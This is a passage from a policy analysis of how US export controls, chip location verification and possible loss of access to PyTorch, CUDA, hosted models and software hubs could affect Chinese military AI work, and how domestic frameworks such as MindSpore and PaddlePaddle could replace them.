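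Satellite positioning works poorly for locating data-centre chips because the signals barely penetrate buildings. Most proposals instead measure how quickly the chip answers a message. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends back the signed number. The signature identifies the chip, and the response time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

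Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in the cable travel at most 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. It may be much closer, even in the next street, because cables take detours, network equipment holds messages briefly, and the chip needs time to sign its answer.

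The measurement therefore places the chip somewhere in a circle of about 3.1 million square kilometres, roughly a third of the area of China. This is still useful if the server is in Singapore, because a 10-millisecond reply proves that the chip isn't in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. But if the server is in Hong Kong, the same reply could come from Guangzhou, Taipei or Hanoi.

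Replies to several servers narrow the area, since the chip must be inside all the circles. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that researchers have found that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts the number at 100 to 500 and the cost at about $25,000 a year each. That would total $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

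Even a good system couldn't identify the building a chip is in. CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from another news site. A distance of 32 km adds only about a third of a millisecond to a signal's round trip through fibre, and ordinary network delays can easily be larger. The check also can't show who is using the chip, and the user may be a customer logged in from another country.

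A smuggler can delay a chip's replies to make it seem farther away, but cannot make them arrive faster than a signal can travel through the cable. So a chip in Beijing can't pass as one in Singapore unless someone extracts its secret key and puts the key in a device there. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns of this and proposes identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of by a key. The method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

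A PLA laboratory could defeat the check by disconnecting the chip. The landmark would then receive no reply, and the check would not show where the chip is. An exporter might still notice that a chip registered to a Malaysian company had stopped responding, so the method is better at detecting possible smuggling than at locating the smuggled chip.

Nvidia already has a product that tracks chips. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* relayed a Reuters report that the company had built an optional service to estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, generally available since May 2026, uses an open-source program that customers install on a server. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program collects data about the chips without changing them and sends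 it to Nvidia's cloud.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, though it gave no starting date. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but Voltgrid News notes that no outsider has checked this.

Fleet Intelligence doesn't fit the definition of a backdoor, because customers know about it and can read its code. It could still be a security problem for an unwary military user, since an American company would learn how many chips the user had and roughly where they were.

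### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the civilian internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with American export rules. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the notice in English. The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material. The phrase groups accidental flaws with deliberate sabotage, much as the Chinese texts on frameworks do. A summons isn't usually a penalty under Chinese law.

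The regulator relied on statements by Americans. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (China Daily, 2025) that some US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and positioning" features. The regulator added that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

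The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced that May. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it required "chip security mechanisms" before export, and these could include regular location checks through a server.

Nvidia immediately denied the charge, saying its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. In August its security chief, David Reber Jr., published NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that kill switches existed and rejected them as a policy. He pointed out that Nvidia's chips are also in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. That is a good reason for Nvidia not to build a kill switch, since a criminal who learned to use it could do enormous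 harm. But Nvidia was the accused party and had Chinese sales to protect, so its denial is weak evidence either way.

The American proposals don't show that the H20 had a tracking function, since lawmakers who want to make one compulsory probably believe that chips lack it. The regulator's case is stronger on feasibility. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, says that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key and communication hardware, so Nvidia could add location checks with only a firmware update. If he is right, a Chinese buyer could receive a chip that doesn't report its location and later install an update that makes it do so.

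Fleet Intelligence has since demonstrated that Nvidia can track its chips if the customer cooperates. Showing that the H20 had a hidden function would require other evidence, such as suspicious network traffic, a copy of the firmware code or photographs of a circuit. None of the sources considered here contains any.

Some Chinese experts were cautious about the alleged backdoors. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, discussed what would happen "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025). He also said that countries commonly summon companies over security concerns. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, was less cautious, writing on 10 August that a hardware backdoor could let someone shut down the H20 remotely.

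All of these accusers and commentators were civilians, so the dispute doesn't show what PLA officers thought of the H20. The nearest link to the military is a report in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed sources, that officials had discouraged firms from using the H20, most strongly for government or national-security work. A government worried about backdoors would be strictest about such work, but this is also where it can most easily tell companies what to buy.

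### The Chip Security Act and related bills

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. This could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical check such as a periodic audit. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who expects an audit can move smuggled chips into or out of a building beforehand. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the bill would also make chip-makers report credible information about diversion to restricted users.

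Audits matter to anyone with an isolated network, because an inspector can count chips that have no internet connection. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page supporting the bill, presents audits as the option for data centres on such networks. It also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes is weaker, providing only that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing. It doesn't stop a company from adding one voluntarily.

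In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, though Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence on 30 November makes his account easier to believe.

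In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. A fourth bill, described in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, would pay people who report chip smuggling.

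| Bill | Main provision | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months; limits on remote access | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Match Act | Tighter limits on selling and servicing chip-making equipment | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
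| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected | Passed the Senate and went to the House |

Politicians in Washington say openly that chip export controls have a military purpose. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 in January 2026 for a separate licensing bill, its chairman, Brian Mast, said the issue was "the future of military warfare", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Chinese officers can read such statements as a warning that their supply of American chips depends on politicians who want to end it.

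### Supply limits on both sides

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China, and in October it issued broader rules on advanced AI chips. Nvidia then made weaker models for Chinese customers, which the US government later restricted too. It effectively banned one of these, the H20, in April 2025, then reversed the decision about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia. A Chinese buyer planning a data centre could hardly rely on any particular model staying available.

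Export rules for the H200 changed in a similar way. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. According to Financial Express, the conditions include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. Washington also imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips entering the United States on their way to China. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

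A US official still called H200 exports minimal in July 2026. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. She didn't explain why or say whether shipments would resume.

Beijing was holding back far more chips than it admitted. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong that month because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. In The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped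 shipping them.

China had already restricted foreign chips in projects it funded. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the authorities had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. The authorities decided case by case on projects that were further along.

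Officials were more flexible with private companies. According to CNA, they reportedly told some companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, with total approvals perhaps below 200,000. Officials wanted the companies to prefer Chinese chips for running finished models. This division makes sense if Beijing sees the H200 as a temporary necessity, because Chinese chips had yet to match some of its capabilities.

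The companies still wanted Nvidia's products and evidently did not regard the risk of a backdoor as a reason to stop buying them. By late October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, which American rules allowed.

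Renting chips abroad used to be another way around the shortage. A location check can't detect this because the chip never leaves its approved site, so the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule on remote access (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

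Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has a score of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company.

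A PLA laboratory with secret data would have little use for rented chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Losing access to them would affect it indirectly, through the Chinese companies that train models abroad and whose models the PLA later adopts.

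## Loss of access to software, models and updates

An exporter can refuse to ship a chip but can't take back code or model weights that a laboratory has already saved. After a cutoff, the laboratory loses future versions and updates, along with any software or models it was using on someone else's computers.

| What the user relies on | Soon after a cutoff | Over the following years |
|---|---|---|
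| Frameworks and weights on the user's own disk | Work as before | Old flaws remain, and newer chips and models may not work |
| Licensed commercial programs | May stop when the licence expires | The user needs a substitute or an illegal copy |
| Models that run on the supplier's computers | Stop at once | The user needs another supplier |
| Accounts on code and model hubs | Private projects may become unreachable | The user has to work on another hub |
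| Security fixes and new versions | No visible change | The user has to copy or write them |

Saved software keeps working only if the laboratory saved everything its programs need, and many programs fetch parts while they run. Hugging Face's tools, for example, download a model from the company's website the first time a program loads it by name. A laboratory that had kept PyTorch but not these parts might be unable to set up its detector on a new computer.

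### What the licences allow

Google publishes TensorFlow under the Apache License 2.0, which gives everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to use, change and pass on the code. The accompanying patent licence ends if the user sues someone for patent infringement over the same software. Google could release the next version on stricter terms, but the Apache licence would still cover the old version. PyTorch's licence does not contain the word "irrevocable", but it excludes no country or purpose and has no procedure for withdrawal. It mainly requires users to keep the copyright notice.

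In *关于构建我国人工智能开源创新生态体系的建议* ("Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem"), Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) call it a weakness that most common open-source licences come from American bodies such as the Apache Foundation. But writing a licence gives a body no power over who uses the software released under it. Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle use the Apache licence, and China has had its own alternative, the Mulan licence, since 2019.

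Meta's licence for Llama forbids military use. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. In November 2024 Meta exempted American national-security agencies and their contractors, and it later added some allied governments. Meta has no practical way to enforce the ban against the PLA, whose researchers have used Llama despite it. Chinese developers have written similar terms. DeepSeek's original licence for its V3 model forbade military use, but the company released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which does not.

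### What American export rules cover

Export rules matter more than licences because they can force a willing supplier to stop. The Export Administration Regulations cover most commercial American goods and software, but they exclude published software, which is roughly software that anyone can get and share without restriction. PyTorch and TensorFlow fit that description.

Published code is not subject to US export regulations, even when the recipient is on the Entity List. In June 2019 the United States listed the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belonged to a research institute of the PLA's General Staff. The law firm Thompson Hine's *U.S. Government Adds Five Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2019) notes that officials would normally refuse licences to send the institute anything covered by the regulations. But Google needed no licence for the institute to download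 TensorFlow, because the code was published.

Even under the exemption, a developer who publishes source code with non-standard encryption must notify the US government. CUDA probably doesn't qualify as published, because Nvidia restricts how others may redistribute it. The exemption also doesn't cover personal help with the software. Since 2021 a separate rule has barred Americans from supporting Chinese military-intelligence organisations without a licence, even if nothing they provide falls under the ordinary export rules.

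Washington could also narrow the exemption. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, so a broad ban would be possible but vulnerable in court. Long and colleagues point to a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, which they say would have ended all AI cooperation between the United States and China. Congress did not pass it that year.

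Recent American policy has mostly favoured open models. The Biden administration's global chip rule of January 2025 would also have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally replaced it in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that in the same month a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models. Officials like these models partly because they give American start-ups a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban on publishing them would hurt those start-ups as well as the PLA.

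### Who has lost access before

The clearest Chinese case concerns MATLAB, an American program for engineering calculations. *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software*, by Lew and Xue, reports that two universities in Harbin lost access to it in June 2020, after the Commerce Department put them on the Entity List. The department accused one of them, Harbin Engineering University, of acquiring American items for PLA programmes in its notice *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (Federal Register, 2020). MATLAB is a closed commercial product, so the export rules apply to it, and its maker can refuse to renew a university's licence.

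Students told Lew and Xue that they had other options, including open-source software. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese telecoms industry association, said the ban would "be inconvenient for the short term" but would push China to develop similar tools, according to CGTN's *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* (2020). *Another Chinese school dodges US software export controls* (Lew, 2020) cites tender documents showing that Beihang University in Beijing bought MATLAB through third parties in China, despite almost 20 years of American restrictions. Washington can therefore take a closed program away from a named university, but a determined buyer may still get it.

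In July 2019, GitHub limited the accounts of developers across whole countries and regions, including Iran, Syria and Crimea, to comply with American sanctions. They lost private projects and paid services, whatever their connection to the military, but could still use public code. In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had a US government licence to restore service in Iran. American sanctions on China target particular organisations and people, so this precedent would be relevant to China only if Washington made them much broader.

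The removal of Russian Linux maintainers is closer to the situation of Chinese engineers who work on PyTorch. Maintainers decide which changes enter the official version of Linux. In October 2024 about a dozen Russians lost that role, and a senior developer cited only "compliance requirements". Another developer later explained that they had been removed because they worked for companies under US sanctions. The Russians could still download Linux and change their own copies, but they no longer helped decide what went into the official version.

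Huawei's engineers kept contributing to Linux because the Entity List only restricts exports to a company, while the Treasury's strictest sanctions forbid Americans to deal with it at all. If the Treasury imposed those sanctions on Huawei, the company's engineers could lose their roles in PyTorch too, because PyTorch has belonged since 2022 to a foundation within the American Linux Foundation. Pressure to exclude foreign maintainers may also grow, since the Pentagon reviews proposed in Just Security would examine maintainers' authority and signs of foreign control.

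OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted Chinese access to their hosted models. OpenAI had never officially served mainland China, but many developers there used its models until July 2024, when it began blocking their programs. Microsoft kept selling access to OpenAI's models to business customers in China. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, even if they operated elsewhere. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited a government order, so these cases show that a supplier can cut off access without one. They have little bearing on an isolated military network, which can't use hosted models.

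### PyTorch and TensorFlow in China

There is no publicly known case of Google, Meta or the US government denying PyTorch or TensorFlow to China, or even to a PLA institution. The "doomsday scenario" that Hu and Soo heard about from the Chinese industry has not happened. The artillery academy in Hefei was still openly using PyTorch in a 2026 paper. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation as a top-tier member in October 2024, more than five years after it was put on the Entity List.

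Some of the obstacles come from China itself. Hugging Face has been unreachable from the mainland without special tools since 2023, and foreign observers generally blame China's internet filters. Long and colleagues say that users in China can't reach the site directly and that connections to GitHub are unreliable, then mention GitHub's restrictions on Iran and Syria. They don't say who is responsible for the access problems in China, so a reader could easily assume that Americans are.

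This record comes from peacetime. In a war over Taiwan, Washington might impose sanctions as broad as those on Iran, which would force American hubs to close many Chinese accounts. Copies of the public code would still exist on servers around the world, including in China.

### The civilian case for backups and participation

Civilian scientists make the fullest Chinese argument about software cutoffs. In 2025, after DeepSeek's success, the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* published a group of articles on open source. One was *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* ("Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development") by Wu Yanjun (2025), deputy director of the academy's Institute of Software. Wu lists foreign software that DeepSeek relied on, including PyTorch, CUDA, NumPy and Docker, and warns that both PyTorch and CUDA could be cut off.

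Wu Yanjun is more convincing about CUDA, a closed product of one company, which the US government already regulates closely. He also points out that DeepSeek gained speed by programming Nvidia's chips in PTX, a low-level language that is part of the CUDA system. The engineering that helped DeepSeek manage with fewer chips therefore still depended on Nvidia. He describes PyTorch as under Meta's control, but the foundation had been running it for more than two years by then, and Chinese users would keep all the existing code after a cutoff.

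His remedies suit a loss of updates better than a sudden loss of access. He wants China to map the open-source components that large models depend on, then pay or train people who can maintain the important ones. His institute began similar work in 2019, and he reports that it now has a full backup of the world's key open-source software and a trusted environment for building programs from it. A backup only preserves old code, so the trained maintainers would matter more over time. His proposals also favour the kind of work his own institute does.

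He recommends that Chinese projects publish on several platforms. GitHub brings them foreign users and contributors, and a copy on a Chinese platform protects them if GitHub closes their accounts. He says he does not want a closed, defensive technology system.

Long and colleagues, including Wu Yanjun, make a stronger case for joining foreign projects. They complain that Chinese companies' cooperation with international open-source foundations is often shallow and that Chinese platforms attract few foreigners. GitHub counted 9.96 million developers in China on its site in the third quarter of 2024, compared with 17.11 million in India. Long and colleagues want a neutral Chinese hosting platform open to the world and a new foundation built around DeepSeek.

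Long and colleagues argue for participation mainly as a way to gain influence and talent, but it could also make a cutoff less damaging. Chinese engineers who write parts of PyTorch can get Chinese chips supported in the official version, and they would know the code well enough to continue developing it without the Americans. The Linux case shows that they could lose their positions, but they would still know the code. Neither article discusses the PLA's needs.

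### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. The deal had not closed by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that it still needed regulators' approval. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people quoted in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

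Hugging Face was already an American company subject to American law, but the purchase would make it part of Nvidia, which needs the US government's permission to sell its best chips abroad and so has more to lose from a dispute with the government. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports that Nvidia told investors that "Government restrictions may negatively impact our business and the Hugging Face platform".

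The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) responded the next day with *英伟达抛千亿收购，中国会出手吗？* ("Nvidia's hundred-billion bid: will China step in?"), which warned that Nvidia could, in theory, affect how people find, download and run Chinese models. It also said that about 41 percent of the models on the platform come from China, which looks like a misreading. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives 41 percent as the Chinese share of *downloads* between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American models.

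A second Guancha article argued that China was winning on models while the United States still owned the "shelf" on which developers find them. ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, had 25 million users and 170,000 models in March 2026, while Hugging Face has 18 million users and more than 3 million models, according to Nvidia. Guancha considers China's hub big enough, but says developers in other countries don't think of it first. This is mainly a worry about Chinese companies losing customers abroad, since a PLA unit that wants Qwen can get it from ModelScope.

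Xu Yong, head of the Chinese open-source company OSCHINA, was calmer about Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face in Zheng (2026), *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，开源社区难逃巨头收购？* ("Can open-source communities escape the giants?"). He said that many people had feared for GitHub's independence when Microsoft bought it in 2018, but that it had developed fairly healthily since. He did expect Nvidia to learn from Hugging Face what its competitors were working on. Xu did not exaggerate the danger, although he had a commercial reason to, since OSCHINA runs Gitee, a Chinese rival to GitHub.

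Beijing might be able to impose conditions on the purchase. According to Guancha, China's competition regulator can demand to review a merger below the usual size threshold if evidence shows that it may restrict competition. When Nvidia bought the network company Mellanox, China set seven conditions and kept two of them secret, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*. In September 2025 the regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions. Chinese officials could similarly ask for equal treatment of Chinese models on Hugging Face, but neither Guancha article quotes an official proposing this.

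### Three years with a frozen framework

PyTorch's history since December 2022 shows roughly what an isolated PLA laboratory would have missed if it had saved version 1.13 that month and never received another.

If the laboratory had been limited to PyTorch 1.13 in 2023, it would have had few problems. Its tank detector would have trained on its old Nvidia card as before. But the standard package of that version doesn't contain code for the H100, so to use those chips, the engineers would have had to rebuild the framework with newer Nvidia software. They would also have gone without the compiler in PyTorch 2.0, which sped up training for many models.

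In December 2024, an old version of an American framework would have made it harder for the laboratory to use a new Chinese model. DeepSeek released V3 that month with most of its weights stored as 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format that PyTorch 1.13 can't represent, and its sample code required version 2.4.1. The laboratory could have converted the weights to 16-bit numbers, but the model's 671 billion parameters would then have taken up about 1,342 gigabytes instead of 671, roughly doubling the memory needed.

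The frozen version also has the "weights-only" flaw that PyTorch's developers disclosed in April 2025, so the laboratory would have had to fix the flaw itself or refuse model files from outside. Moving to Chinese chips would not have been simple either, because Huawei's software for connecting PyTorch to Ascend chips is built for particular versions of PyTorch.

Copying security fixes into an old version is manageable, since three years of fixes would take one engineer about a year. This estimate assumes 34 flaws a year, the number Lohn counted on TensorFlow's security page for 2020. It also assumes that adapting each fix takes one day in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, because the old and new code grow further apart. The total is 34 + 68 + 136 = 238 working days.

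Keeping up with everything else takes far more work. About 500 people made roughly 4,000 changes to PyTorch between versions 2.4 and 2.5, which came out three months apart. At that rate, the official version gains about 48,000 changes in three years. A single academy would not need most of them, but it would have to find the ones it did need and make them work with its older code.

Organisations across China could share that burden, since companies such as Huawei and Alibaba already employ engineers who know PyTorch well. They could probably still get new versions too. As long as the developers kept publishing, someone in a third country could download each release and pass it on, which the licence allows. An isolated laboratory is more likely to end up with a three-year-old framework because its own security staff are slow to approve updates than because Washington has cut it off.

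## Domestic frameworks, chips and models as replacements

A Chinese laboratory can switch to a framework made in China instead of maintaining an old copy of PyTorch. The two main ones are PaddlePaddle, which the search company Baidu released in 2016, and MindSpore, which Huawei opened to the public in March 2020. Huawei also makes the Ascend chips and CANN, the software that lets frameworks use them. The company supports customers who run PyTorch on those chips as well as those who move to MindSpore.

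### How PaddlePaddle and MindSpore work

A framework represents a neural network as a graph of operators, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two matrices. Take a tiny network with one weight, w, which should turn the input x into the answer y. Its loss is:

L = (wx − y)²

The graph has three operators. One multiplies w by x, the next subtracts y, and the last squares the result. To train the network, the framework works backwards through the graph to find how the loss changes with the weight:

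dL/dw = 2x(wx − y)

If x is 3, y is 12 and w is 2, this comes to −36. The negative sign means a larger w would reduce the loss, so training increases w. The framework treats each of the millions of weights in a tank detector the same way.

With a dynamic graph, the framework runs each operator as soon as the program reaches it, so engineers can easily find mistakes by stopping to check any intermediate result. The framework can instead collect the whole graph and compile it before running it, which is called a static graph. The compiler might merge the three operators into one, so that the chip doesn't have to store wx and wx − y and read them back. CAICT explained in 2022 that static graphs usually run faster but are less flexible. Both Chinese frameworks let engineers develop a model with a dynamic graph and then convert it to a static one.

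PaddlePaddle and MindSpore differ more in the chips they support. Chen Guo (陈果), Zeng Yifu (曾一夫) and colleagues (2025), in *国产 AI 芯片软件生态白皮书* ("White paper on the software ecosystem of Chinese AI chips"), report that PaddlePaddle and its deployment tools run on Nvidia GPUs, Baidu's own Kunlun chips, Ascend, and chips from the Chinese companies Cambricon and Hygon. MindSpore is much more closely tied to Ascend. It passes the computation graph to CANN, which compiles it and schedules the work on the chip. PaddlePaddle therefore gives a military buyer more choice of chip supplier, while MindSpore should perform better on Ascend chips.

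China also has smaller frameworks. Tsinghua University's Jittor builds networks from 18 basic operators, so engineers adapting it to a new chip only have to optimise those. CAICT says that OneFlow, made by a start-up, had customers in the military industry by 2022, but doesn't say what they used it for.

### How many people use them

PaddlePaddle's GitCode page ranks it first in China's deep-learning platform market. The Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网) reported that figures from the organisers of a MindSpore conference in December 2025 ranked MindSpore first in China and second in the world. Neither claim includes enough detail to check.

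| Figure | Date | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 18.08 million developers using PaddlePaddle or ERNIE, Baidu's language models | November 2024 | Baidu |
| 23.33 million developers and 760,000 enterprises, same definition | September 2025 | Baidu |
| More than 13 million MindSpore downloads since 2020, and 52,000 contributors | December 2025 | MindSpore |
| 87.2 million PyTorch downloads in 30 days | June 2026 | pepy.tech, from PyPI data |
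| 1.36 million downloads in 30 days of PaddleOCR, a text-recognition tool built on PaddlePaddle | Mid-2026 | pepy.tech, from PyPI data |
| 28,259 MindSpore downloads in 30 days | November 2026 | pepy.tech, from PyPI data |

Baidu must be defining "developer" very broadly to reach these figures, the later of which comes from Deep News' *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng* (2025). GitHub counted fewer than 10 million developers in all of China in late 2024. Many of Baidu's 18 million may have used an ERNIE model without writing a program in PaddlePaddle.

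PyTorch has about 3,000 times as many PyPI downloads as MindSpore, according to pepy.tech's *torch* and *mindspore* pages. This exaggerates the gap, because many Chinese users download software from domestic servers that PyPI doesn't count, and automated testing inflates the totals. MindSpore's own download figure is more than 12 times its all-time PyPI total. But even if that figure is right, PyTorch gets as many PyPI downloads in about four and a half days as MindSpore has had in nearly six years. PaddlePaddle has at least one product with wide appeal, PaddleOCR, as pepy.tech's *paddleocr* page shows.

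The number of people who work on a framework's code matters more for security than the number who download it. In January 2022, CAICT counted 2,137 contributors to PyTorch on GitHub, 524 to PaddlePaddle and 267 to MindSpore. MindSpore had another 774 on the Chinese site Gitee, for a total of at most 1,041, since some people probably contributed on both sites. In the same paper, CAICT credited MindSpore with more than 4,000 "community contributors", so most of the 52,000 that the project now claims have probably never changed the framework's code.

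Government support explains some of MindSpore's growth. CAICT wrote in 2022 that MindSpore had become the main choice for AI computing centres built by local governments, and that more than 100 universities taught it. None of these figures measures how many PLA units use either framework.

### Rewriting a tank detector in MindSpore

Suppose a PLA laboratory has trained a tank detector in PyTorch on an Nvidia card and now has to use Ascend chips. (Wu and colleagues in Hefei describe no such move.) Most of the detector consists of standard layers, for which PyTorch calls Nvidia's libraries. One part is a custom operator written in CUDA that lets the detector examine a few chosen points in a picture instead of every point.

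If the laboratory chooses MindSpore, its engineers have to rewrite the model, the training program and much of the code that loads the pictures. Many functions have similar names in PyTorch and MindSpore but behave differently. For example, a standard 3 × 3 filter in PyTorch adds no border by default, so a picture 640 pixels wide comes out 638 wide, while MindSpore's version adds a border and returns 640. An engineer would notice this quickly, because the next layer would probably report an error.

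Other differences cause no error message. Many detectors contain layers that keep a running average of the data they see in training and use it afterwards. Both frameworks control this average with a setting called momentum. A momentum of 0.1 gives new data a weight of 10 percent in PyTorch but 90 percent in MindSpore, where the number is the weight of the old average. An engineer who copied the setting from PyTorch to MindSpore would get an average that reflected almost only the last few pictures. The detector might then perform badly in the air even if it looked fine in training.

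The laboratory can keep its trained weights, since they are only numbers, but it has to rename them and check that each one goes to the right layer. It must also replace the custom CUDA operator. In return, CANN can optimise the whole graph for Ascend. Chen Guo and colleagues say this makes training significantly more efficient than a general-purpose connection would, though they give no measurements. The laboratory will have to rewrite code again whenever it wants a new detector published only in PyTorch.

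### Keeping PyTorch and replacing CUDA

Huawei's other route requires far less rewriting of code. According to Ascend's *TorchNPU* page, the user installs CANN and the chip's driver, then the standard PyTorch package from PyTorch's own server, then Huawei's adapter, torch_npu. The user also changes the device in the program from "cuda" to "npu", Huawei's term for its AI processors. When the program multiplies two matrices, PyTorch passes the job to the adapter through a slot reserved for outside hardware, and the adapter calls the matching operator in CANN. PyTorch still builds the graph, computes the derivatives and updates the weights.

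Chen Guo and colleagues say that most engineers who write only Python can move to Ascend by changing the device and installing the plug-in. Those with their own CUDA code have to rewrite it to CANN's rules. The Chinese chip company Moore Threads tries to spare its customers this work by giving its libraries nearly the same functions as Nvidia's, so customers can often just recompile their code.

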